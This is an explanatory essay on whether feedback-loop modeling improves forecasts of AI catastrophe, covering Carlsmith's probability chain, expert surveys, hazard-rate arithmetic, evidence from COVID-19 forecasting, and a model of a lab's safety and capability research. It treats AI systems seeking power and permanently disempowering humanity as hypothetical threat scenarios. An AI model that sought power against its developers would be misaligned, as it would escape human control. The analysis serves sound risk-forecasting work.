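# What feedback-loop modeling can and cannot add to forecasts of AI risk

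## Fixed-probability forecasts and feedback models of AI risk

AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, mainly through people losing control of it. Many estimates of this risk are static forecasts, which assign a fixed probability to the catastrophe, or to each step leading to it, without explicitly modeling how developers, rival states, voters and governments would respond as events unfolded. A feedback model includes those responses explicitly. In such a model, the present value of a quantity affects its later value through other quantities. For example, more capable AI causes more accidents, the accidents lead to stricter rules, and the rules slow the growth of capability.

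### A chain of six probabilities

Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known static forecast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He split the route to catastrophe into six conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition, by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
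| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

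Carlsmith reported the result as about 5 percent. He thought routes outside the chain might add a percentage point or two, and he called the numbers unstable. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his overall estimate to above 10 percent.

The arithmetic is sound, since a conditional probability can average over every way that people might respond, and Carlsmith's do. For example, Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots (harmful or alarming AI events, short of catastrophe, that could lead people to act against larger dangers) before the fourth condition was met, so for that condition to hold, people must have failed to respond to them adequately. The 65 percent in the fourth row includes his judgment about that failure, along with guesses about market pressure and regulation, and a reader cannot separate them.

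Some invented numbers illustrate this limitation. Suppose the trillion-dollar failure has a 90 percent chance if people respond badly to warning shots and a 30 percent chance if they respond well. Carlsmith's 65 percent then implies a 42 percent chance of a good response. Raising that chance to 70 percent lowers the fourth row to 48 percent and the whole chain to 3.8 percent. But a good response would surely also affect the fifth row, since a government that had acted on early warnings would be better placed to contain a large failure. The chain doesn't show how much the fifth row should change.

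Carlsmith's report has a section on corrective feedback loops, in which serious failures lead to recalls, new laws, changed safety standards and perhaps international bans. Carlsmith explains that he didn't model these loops separately because such scenarios are hard to analyze when "so many actors, factors, and feedback loops are in play."

### What current surveys hold fixed

Surveys have since become a common way to get such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel survey from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put this chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1, 5 and 10 percent if progress up to 2030 is rapid.

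The speed of progress is a premise in these questions, so forecasters could not answer that progress would start fast and then slow down because something went wrong. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a 50 percent chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The survey therefore gives separate probabilities for the accident, the restriction and the catastrophe, and a feedback model would add the links between them. The forecasters' written reasons included such links. Some expected warning events to trigger protective rules before a catastrophe could grow so large, and optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

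In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) handled responses differently, asking 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over five years under two scenarios. In the first, organizations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts." For AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was 8 points lower in the second scenario, at 9 percent. Their threshold for a catastrophe, for example a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, is much lower than the other survey's, so the two surveys' figures are not comparable. The difference between the scenarios at least shows that experts expect responses to matter a lot. It does not show which scenario will come about, or whether harm in the first would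 prompt the efforts described in the second. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

Four responses tend to disappear into fixed numbers like these:

- Safety research and AI capabilities act on each other. Stronger models help safety researchers, and they also give those researchers more dangerous systems to make safe.
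- Developers and states race, changing their speed or caution in reaction to a rival. Saeri and colleagues' list has "competitive dynamics" as one risk among 24, with a probability of its own, though a race would do much of its damage by making the other risks worse.
- Governments regulate. In June 2026, days after the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.
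- Developers, the public and officials react to warning shots, or fail to.

### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

The usual vocabulary for responses of this kind comes from system dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and found that they produced the cycle even without changes in the wider economy. Computers soon took over the calculation. A program stores the current amount of each quantity in the model, calculates how fast each is changing, moves time forward a little and repeats. Forrester and colleagues later applied the method to the world economy in the models World2 and World3.

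A stock is an accumulated amount, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst whom Forrester trained, illustrated this with a bathtub. The water is the stock, the tap and the drain are flows, and the water level changes slowly even if you turn the tap suddenly. In AI, one stock is safety knowledge, which consists of methods for making models behave as intended and for checking that they do. Safety research is the flow that adds to it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this in an economic model of the "takeoff period," which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, safety research adds 0.086 units of knowledge a month, and one year's worth cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

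A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In Gan's scenario, research runs ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, with the same computing power. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and AI takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and about 3 months to cover the rest.

Some of that acceleration comes from outside the loop, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Computing power is therefore exogenous (set by the modeler), while capability is endogenous (computed by the model). The modeler chooses which quantities to treat as exogenous, and that choice can vary even within one person's work. In the racing paper, rival labs choose their own speed. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), models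 a single lab and includes the rival only as a fixed limit on how late that lab may be.

A balancing loop opposes a change. One rule in the companion paper creates such a loop by capping the monthly risk of catastrophe. When a lab reaches the cap, it slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. This correction is instant in the model. In reality, there would be a delay between the change in risk and the response, because outside assessors would need time to measure the risk and officials would need time to act on the measurement.

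Delay can turn a stabilizing rule into one that overshoots. Suppose a regulator wants at most 100,000 AI agents running power grids, and each month licenses a quarter of the room left under the limit. With $x_t$ for the number of agents in month $t$, in thousands, and reports that arrive three months late, the rule is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(100 - x_{t-3}).$$

Starting from zero, the rule gives these numbers with up-to-date and with late reports:

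| Month | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date reports | 25 | 44 | 68 | 82 | 90 | 97 |
| Reports three months old | 25 | 50 | 100 | 131 | 138 | 106 |

The number gradually approaches the limit and never passes it if the reports are up to date. If they are late, even though nobody in the example is careless or dishonest, the regulator keeps issuing licenses for three months after the number has passed the limit, then withdraws too many, and the number ends up below it.

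Meadows stresses that whether a delay is long depends on how fast the thing being controlled changes. If a quantity doubles every six months, a government that takes a year to act on a measurement will face four times the amount it measured. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a government that took three months to act on the news that AI had reached the halfway mark would be acting just as the period ended, and Gan places three quarters of the total danger in those last three months. The regulator in the power-grid example can at least take back the extra licenses, but Meadows warns that where damage becomes irreversible past a threshold, a delay that is too long leads to "overshoot and collapse."

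### From hazard to probability

To put catastrophe into a model that runs through time, modelers use a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Write $\lambda(t)$ for the hazard rate and $Q(t)$ for the probability that there has been no catastrophe by time $t$. Over a short interval $dt$ the world gets through with probability $1 - \lambda(t)\,dt$, so

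$$Q(t+dt) = Q(t)\,\bigl(1 - \lambda(t)\,dt\bigr), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = -\lambda(t)\,Q(t).$$

Since $Q(0) = 1$, the solution at time $T$ is $Q(T) = e^{-H}$, where $H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt$ is the hazard added up over the period. The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. Then $H = 12 \times 0.01 = 0.12$, and $P = 1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. The probability is a little under 12 percent because each later month adds to it only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

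The distinction between $H$ and $P$ hardly matters when they are small, but it does when they are large. A 75 percent probability corresponds to $H = \ln 4$, about 1.39, so a policy that halves the hazard throughout lowers the probability to 50 percent, not to half of 75 percent, which is 37.5. A hazard rate is also different from a monthly probability. A constant rate of 0.5 a month gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe in the first month.

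The formula also shows that a single probability does not determine how the risk is distributed over time. A 5 percent chance by 2070 means that $H$ is about 0.051. Spread evenly over the 49 years from 2021, that is roughly 0.1 percent a year, but the same total could be concentrated in a few months of the 2060s. Both histories have the same static forecast, though they leave very different amounts of time to notice and respond.

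In a model with warning shots, a chance event can set off a response, so $H$ differs between possible histories. $P$ is then the average of $1 - e^{-H}$ over those histories, and putting the average $H$ into the formula overestimates it. Suppose an early accident has a 50 percent chance of happening and would lead to strong rules, so $H$ is 0.2 if it happens and 1.8 if it doesn't. The average $H$ is 1, which gives a probability of 63 percent. The correct probability is the average of 18 and 83 percent, or about 51 percent.

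### Three uses of a model

People build models to predict, to compare policies, and to make their assumptions explicit, and a model can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another. In the main scenario of Gan's racing paper, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. This figure is an input, though a reader could easily mistake it for a prediction. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan scaled the hazard until the model reproduced it. Gan says clearly that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate the risk.

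The model does produce a comparison of two policies. When Gan makes every racing lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research, the probability falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. A rule for all the labs that limits how much computing power they may put into making AI more capable lowers it to 4.1 percent. The ranking of the two policies could well be right even if all three probabilities are badly off, but it could also be wrong, because it depends on the same assumptions about how fast safety knowledge builds up.

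Joshua Epstein, who models epidemics and societies, makes the case for the third use in *Why Model?* (2008), a lecture that lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running an implicit model whose assumptions nobody can inspect, so the choice is whether to write it down. Gan, for instance, counts hazard only during the takeoff period, and so assumes that the danger ends when the period does. A critic who finds that too hopeful can change the assumption and run the model again. A critic cannot do the same with the guess about warning shots that is part of Carlsmith's 65 percent.

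A feedback model needs more assumptions than a static forecast, however, and stating them does not make them true. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The figure of 0.086 units a month comes from fitting the model to another judgment in the AI Futures Project's example. A forecaster who adds a feedback loop therefore replaces one uncertain number with several, which may make the forecast worse. There is no track record of AI catastrophes to test whether feedback loops improve forecasts, but epidemic forecasters can compare models with and without people's responses against what happened.

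## When modeling people's responses improves a forecast

A static forecast such as Carlsmith's already averages over the ways people might respond, and one experienced forecaster's judgment may well be more accurate than the product of six poor guesses about how legislatures behave. Anyone building a feedback model therefore has to show that the static forecast averages incorrectly or that the question requires more than an average.

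### Where averaging goes wrong

Averaging a single number is safe, but averaging two numbers separately and then multiplying them can give the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an early AI incident serious enough for governments to react. In this example, catastrophe happens if a dangerous capability arrives within the forecast period and the safeguards around it fail. An incident leads to rules that slow the capability down and strengthen the safeguards.

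| | Capability arrives | Safeguards fail, if it arrives | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident (50% chance) | 40% | 8% | 3.2% |
| No incident (50% chance) | 60% | 32% | 19.2% |
| Average of the two rows | 50% | 20% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the two averages, 50 percent and 20 percent, gives 10 percent. The correct total is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.08 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.32 \;=\; 0.016 + 0.096 \;=\; 0.112,$$

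or 11.2 percent. The first answer is too low because the capability tends to arrive in the same histories in which the safeguards are weak. Write $A$ for the chance of arrival and $F$ for the chance of failure in a given history. Then the average of $A \times F$ equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of $A$ and $F$, which measures how far they move together. Here each row lies 10 points from the average on $A$ and 12 points on $F$, in the same direction, so the covariance is $0.10 \times 0.12 = 0.012$. The error can also go the other way. If an incident made rivals rush, so that the capability arrived with probability 60 percent after an incident and 40 percent without one, the correct total would be 8.8 percent.

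A defender of static forecasts can reasonably reply that the forecaster's second question should have been how likely the safeguards are to fail *given that the capability has arrived*. Among histories in which it arrives, 40 percent had an incident and 60 percent did not, so the answer is $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 32 = 22.4$ percent. Multiplying this by the 50 percent chance that the capability arrives gives 11.2 percent, without any simulation. Carlsmith's chain has this form. Whether his numbers are right then depends on whether he could do the reweighting in his head, which is manageable with two histories and much harder with dozens.

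The size of the error also matters. Here it is 1.2 percentage points, much smaller than the uncertainty from the inputs. If the 32 percent in the second row could be anywhere from 20 to 45 percent, the total could be anywhere from 7.6 to 15.1 percent. A forecaster who only wants the total would do better to spend a week refining that one number than modeling the link.

### Conditional forecasts as an alternative

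The easiest way to keep the link is to ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another has happened. A set of them can fill in a table like the one above.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this on AI risk in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction estimate would change if it did or didn't happen. Among the questions the researchers scored for how much the answer would teach the superforecasters, the most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and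 meet an ineffectual response, which is partly a question about how people respond. It scored 6.3 percent of the possible maximum, and the runner-up scored 3.6 percent. The sample of eight forecasters was tiny, and the method took a great deal of labor. The forecasting site Metaculus has since opened conditional questions on four of the events to the public.

Conditional forecasts can also provide useful policy comparisons without a simulation. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert's baseline forecast was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if large language models had enabled half of non-experts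 to make live influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required DNA-synthesis firms to screen customers and orders.

The forecasts were weakest on timing. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The conditional figures are still usable, because a reader can look up the risk for a world in which the capability exists. But a government that planned its safeguards for 2030 would have been years late, and it could not have used those figures to estimate how much harm the delay might do. The incident example has the same limitation. Its 8 percent figure averages over incidents that come years before the dangerous capability and incidents that come only weeks before it, when no rule could take effect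 in time. Making regulators a year faster would lower that figure, but the table has no row for the speed of regulators.

Repeated responses are harder still. An incident may bring rules, a quiet period may loosen them, and a second incident may bring them back. If each of ten years either has an incident or doesn't, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories, and no panel will give a probability for each. A simulation needs only one rule for what happens in a year, applied ten times. Forecasters could instead ask about a few combinations, but even this is rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The organizers noted that they had not asked how the events in their questions were correlated, so they could not tell how participants would update if several happened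 together.

Modeling people's responses can also improve forecasts about policies nobody has tried. Dynomight (2025) points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of choosing policies by prediction market, that the probability of A if you *observe* B can differ from the probability of A if you *do* B. For example, forecasters might give a low risk of catastrophe in worlds with strict AI licensing mainly because careful governments pass strict laws. A careless government that copied the law would benefit less from it. Warning shots are ambiguous in the same way, because they are evidence of danger and also prompt people to act. The Forecasting Research Institute has seen them raise experts' estimates of AI risk in one small study and lower them in another.

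A simulation has this problem too, because its modeler has to assume what effect the law would have, but critics can see that assumption.

### What COVID-19 forecasts showed

The evidence on whether simulating people's responses makes a forecast more accurate comes from epidemics. Around 2014, some experts warned that Ebola could kill millions of people in West Africa, but far fewer died. Stanford Medicine attributes part of the gap to people changing their behavior, which traditional models treated as a fixed outside influence. Modelers have since tried two ways to account for such changes. *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models* (2024), a review of 37 papers, classifies the responses as exogenous or endogenous. The modeler sets an exogenous response directly, for example by lowering the rate of contact for the weeks of a lockdown, while an endogenous response depends on the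 state of the disease.

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) provides the best evidence that modeling people's responses can improve a forecast. It compares 490,210 forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, made with 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021. The forecasts covered 57 places and looked 1 to 20 weeks ahead. Some of the models were mechanistic, meaning that they simulated how infection passes from person to person. Others fitted curves to past data or used machine learning. The non-mechanistic models did better than ordinary mechanistic ones for the first few weeks ahead, but worse beyond four to five weeks. Mechanistic models that reset their stocks to match the latest data before each forecast did best, on average, at both ranges.

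This comparison provides little evidence about people's responses, because a model can include a mechanism for contagion without including one for caution. Rahmandad and colleagues could confirm only one model in the set that computed people's responses internally. That model, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, switched restrictions on or off when predicted deaths in a place crossed 8 per million people a day.

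So they built a model of their own to test the loop. It has four stocks for each state: people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed by recovery or death. The loop is in the transmission rate $\beta$, which sets how fast infectious people infect others:

$$\beta = \frac{\beta_0\, w}{(1 + \alpha f)^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the rate when nobody takes precautions, $w$ adjusts for the weather, and $f$ is the perceived risk, a smoothed and delayed version of the death rate. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly people and governments respond. As deaths rise, $f$ rises after a delay, people take more precautions, and transmission falls. When deaths drop, people relax and the next wave can begin. The model has separate delays for rising and falling risk because people may take up precautions faster than they drop them.

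For each of 46 dates, Rahmandad and colleagues fitted the model to the data available up to the day before and forecast the next 20 weeks in 53 states and territories. It ranked second at horizons beyond five weeks, and its forecasts were still informative at 20 weeks. It also beat the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually hard to beat. Without the behavioral loop, the model did much worse than that median and worse than most of the individual models. Resetting the stocks made a smaller difference, and none beyond eight weeks.

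This is a strong result for the feedback loop, but it has limits. Without the loop, only the weather and the number of susceptible people change the spread in the model, and a forecaster can do better than that without modeling feedback. Youyang Gu, an independent modeler, built one of the two leading long-range models, using past data to set separate transmission rates for the periods before restrictions, during them, and after reopening. Rahmandad and colleagues also built their model after the fact and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. Their test period ended before vaccines and the Delta variant had changed the course of deaths, and they scored only each model's single best guess, not how accurate its uncertainty estimates were. Epidemics in neighboring states rise and fall together, so a model that gets one national peak right by luck looks good in dozens of places at once.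 Rahmandad and colleagues conclude that reliable comparisons need thousands of test points. Only a handful of models regularly forecast more than 12 weeks ahead, so the rankings at the longest range mean little.

Another result in the study favors static forecasts. Many of the 61 models did worse than a forecast that repeated the latest death count. This is because the feedback loop pulls the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, toward 1. Suppose the number would be 3 if nobody took precautions, and take $\gamma = 1$. Deaths hold steady when $1 + \alpha f = 3$, that is, when caution has cut transmission to a third. Above that level of deaths, people become more careful and deaths fall, and below it they relax and deaths rise. Repeating the latest count is therefore a static forecast that already includes the effect of the feedback. It works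 well, but it can't predict when the next peak will come or what would happen if people stopped responding.

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, used that kind of constant forecast as their baseline. They used three models that treat behavior differently to make four-week forecasts of deaths during the first wave in nine places, including London and Jakarta. Their error score penalizes missing the outcome and giving too wide a range.

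| How the model treats behavior | Median error (baseline = 1) | Forecasts better than baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous: people move into and out of a careful group as deaths change | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Exogenous: phone data on people's movements, held at the last observed level | 0.67 | 60% |
| Endogenous: a formula lowers transmission as recent and total deaths rise | 0.83 | 58% |

All three models beat the baseline overall. But computing the response gave at most a small advantage over measuring it and holding it fixed, and one of the two ways of computing it did clearly worse. In Rio de Janeiro, the model in the last row did significantly worse than repeating the latest number. Gozzi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two endogenous models to the form of the response, which is more flexible in the first. In the third model, part of the caution depends on total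 deaths so far, which can only grow, so that part never wears off. Similar results are also to be expected over a horizon as short as four weeks, which is near the range at which Rahmandad and colleagues saw mechanistic models start to outperform others.

More data on behavior did not reliably improve forecasts either. *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* (2025) compared a model using up-to-date foot-traffic data with a version that used only the foot-traffic data from one week in June 2020. The up-to-date version made better one-week-ahead forecasts in the winter of 2020 and worse ones in the summer.

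Models can also fit the same data well but differ widely in how they explain it. In Santiago de Chile, the first two models in the table fitted past deaths about equally well, but the one using phone data put the reproduction number at the start of the epidemic at 4.2, while the one with the careful group put it at 1.9. They therefore imply very different outcomes if people had not changed their behavior, which is what a government wants to know when choosing a policy.

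Leaving out the response biases such estimates in a predictable direction. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted models for 20 US locations from March to July 2020, with and without a response to deaths. The models with a response fitted better in at least 18 locations. Those without one gave a lower initial reproduction number in every location, typically by about 1.3, but overestimated the share of people who would eventually catch the disease, typically by about 3 percentage points. A model without the response has to fit a fast rise and a slow decline with a single transmission rate. That rate is too low for the start, when nobody was being careful, and too high for later, when many people were.

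This study tests how well models fit the past, and a model with one more adjustable number will usually fit better. Pant and colleagues used a statistical comparison that partly accounts for this, and it still favored the simpler model in two places, slightly in Iowa and strongly, at about 50 to 1, in New York. The result for New York came even though people there had changed their behavior a great deal. Deaths there rose and fell almost symmetrically, and the researchers could not tell from the deaths alone whether a steep fall meant a weak response or a very fast one.

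### What carries over to AI

Epidemic modelers got new death counts every week, covering several waves in many places, and could constantly correct their models. Rahmandad and colleagues could score each version of their model on 46,116 comparisons. There has been no AI catastrophe to score forecasts against, and if one happened, it might prevent any further data from being collected.

Even with all that data, timing was still hard to predict. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, evaluated seven multi-country models. For forecasts issued in October 2020, the median error in total deaths grew from 1 percent at one week to 27 percent at 12 weeks. The typical error in the date of a peak was 29 days when forecast eight weeks ahead. AI forecasters have to predict years ahead whether a law will come before or after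 a capability.

Some partial checks exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomized trial that tested how much language models help people with laboratory work. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Checks like this can correct one link in a model but may do little for the total. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics ended with 0.12 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the best questions the groups could find would close only about 5 percent of the gap when its answer arrives in 2030. One of their main disagreements was about how well society would respond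 to dangerous AI. A feedback model can turn that disagreement into numbers for the speed and strength of the response, but it has no data to show which group's numbers are right.

Leaving out people's responses could also make an AI risk forecast either too high or too low. For epidemics, Pant and colleagues prove that, for a given initial reproduction number, leaving out the response can never make the predicted epidemic too small. Their proof relies on the response only ever reducing transmission, whereas AI developers may respond to a rival's progress by cutting safety work, which is a reinforcing loop. Forecasters of AI risk also can't count on a steady level like the one that made repeating last week's COVID-19 deaths a decent forecast. COVID-19 caused deaths every week, and people kept adjusting to them. People can adjust to an irreversible AI catastrophe only before it happens, in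 response to smaller harms that may or may not come, or to a forecast that frightens them into acting.

Two limited lessons from epidemic forecasting carry over to AI risk. When people respond strongly and soon enough to affect outcomes within the forecast period, their response can matter more than anything else in the model. But modeling that response in the wrong form can make the forecast worse than assuming behavior stays fixed. None of the epidemic evidence suggests that a feedback model will estimate the probability of AI catastrophe more accurately than a careful static model.

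### When a feedback model is worth its cost

The choice of method depends on what the forecast is for. If someone needs the probability of an event by a given date and can name one or two responses that matter, the better method is to list the ways those responses could go and collect a forecast conditional on each. A simulation is worth considering when the answer depends on the order or speed of events, on a response that recurs, or on a policy with no precedent.

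The response must also have time to take effect within the forecast period. If new legislation takes two years to have any effect, a forecast for the next twelve months can treat the law as fixed, but a forecast for the next twenty years has to allow for the law tightening and loosening several times.

The link is worth testing in a crude table, like the one for the incident, before anyone builds a model. In that table, the link raised the total risk only from 10 to 11.2 percent, which is too small a change to justify a simulation. But the same table puts the risk at 3.2 percent after an incident and 19.2 percent without one. If the forecaster is advising a government that could adopt the post-incident rules without waiting for an incident, most of the value lies in finding out whether those rules cause the difference and how quickly they could take effect. A model that separates these two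 questions is worth some trouble.

Each link also needs some evidence independent of the catastrophe estimate. A modeler might look at how long governments took to regulate other industries after accidents, or how much computing power labs have moved into safety research under pressure. Without evidence of a response's strength, or even its direction, simulating it still relies on a guess and makes that guess harder to notice.

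Rahmandad and colleagues advise starting small, and their model had four stocks and about six main fitted parameters for each place. An AI modeler can also copy their test by running the model with each loop removed in turn and comparing the results with a static forecast, as epidemic forecasters compare theirs with a baseline that repeats last week's deaths. If removing a loop changes neither the probability nor the choice between policies, the modeler should leave it out.

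## Modeling how safety research and AI capabilities affect each other

Safety research and capability research use the same chips, and progress in either changes what the other can achieve. A forecast that projects each trend separately omits these links. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, included several of them in the November 2026 takeoff model from which some of the earlier examples come.

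| Link | Effect on danger | Place in the model's main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI is harder to control | Raises it | Included |
| Stronger AI speeds up capability research | Either way | Included |
| Stronger AI speeds up safety research | Lowers it | Left out, tested separately |
| Safety knowledge protects later models | Lowers it | Included |
| The two kinds of research compete for computing power | Either way | Included |
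| Safety research also makes AI more capable | Either way | Left out, tested separately |
| Better safety encourages developers to take more risk | Raises it | Left out |

Faster capability research leaves less time to learn how to control each AI model, but it also shortens the time people are exposed to each one. Much of the mathematics is about which effect is larger.

Modelers can write the first link in more than one way. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a "safety tax," $\theta$, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent and safety spending stays the same. With $\theta = 0.5$, a developer who raises performance by 10 percent reduces safety by about 5 percent. A negative $\theta$ would mean that better systems are easier to make safe. Gan instead makes the hazard rise with capability.

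### Computing power, capability, knowledge and hazard

In Gan's model, capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, and computing power $K$ doubles every six months. The lab puts a share $x$ of its computing power into capability research, $s$ into safety research and $i$ into serving customers, so $x + s + i = 1$. At full speed these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability grows at the rate

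$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{xK}.$$

The factor $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of researchers who work with a model of capability $F$. Its tenfold rise over the period drives the reinforcing loop. At a given date and capability, pace scales with the square root of research share, so a lab that halves its share keeps 71 percent of its pace. It finishes at month 22.1 instead of month 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

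The stock of safety knowledge, $S$, grows at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}.$$

The yield $\sigma$ is 0.0861 a month, and $y$ equals 1 at the usual safety share of 5 percent. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a lab learns something by studying the models it has deployed. The other half does need it, with diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by about a fifth, and putting every chip into safety research makes it only 2.74 times as fast.

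Capability and knowledge together give the hazard rate:

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\,\right] e^{-S}.$$

The term in brackets is the hazard before any safety knowledge, and $e^{-S}$ is the fraction of that hazard that remains. Adding 0.69 ($\ln 2$) to $S$ halves the hazard. A month of research at the usual share multiplies the hazard by $e^{-0.0861} = 0.917$, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, including the hazard from models nobody has built yet.

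The equation for capability does not include safety knowledge, $S$. In the model, what a lab learns about safety therefore does not affect how fast it develops capability, unless a regulator's rule links the two.

### Running a model and building a stronger one

The terms in the bracket represent two kinds of danger. State hazard, $h(F)$, comes from having a model of a given capability in use, since each month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard, $k(F)$, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Step hazard depends on how much capability the lab adds, so multiplying $k(F)$ by the pace gives a monthly rate.

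Slowing down affects state hazard and step hazard differently. A lab that takes twice as long to cover the same range of capability spends twice as many months with each model but takes the same steps. In Gan's scenario, each kind of hazard makes up half of the full-speed total of 1.386. If the lab went at half the pace and learned nothing in the extra time, state hazard would double from 0.693 to 1.386, step hazard would stay at 0.693, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 87.5 percent.

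Extra time therefore helps only if the lab learns from it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, Gan explains that a slower lab knows more when it reaches each level of capability but spends more months at that level. One of Gan's rules holds capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and safety research to 25 percent, which stretches the takeoff period to 30 months. With the yield above, this rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 16 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, the same rule would raise the probability from 75 to about 80 percent.

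During a pause in capability research there is no step hazard, but state hazard continues. For a short pause after which the lab resumes its old path, Gan calculates the hazard that each month saves as

$$v = mA - w,$$

where $m$ is the knowledge a month adds, $A$ is the cumulative hazard still ahead and $w$ is the state hazard of the model already in use. At the start of the takeoff period, $v = 0.0861 \times 1.386 - 0.002 = 0.117$. Just before month 16 it turns negative. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

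### A twelve-month pause

Suppose the lab stops capability research for 12 months at the very start, keeps 5 percent of its computing power in safety research, and then follows the full-speed path exactly. Computing power stands still during the pause. The year adds $12 \times 0.0861 = 1.033$ to $S$, which leaves 36 percent of the later hazard. The first model's state hazard is only 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge builds up, so waiting adds just 0.018. The total is

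$$H = 1.386 \times e^{-1.033} + 0.018 = 0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511,$$

and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-0.511}$, or 40 percent, down from 75.

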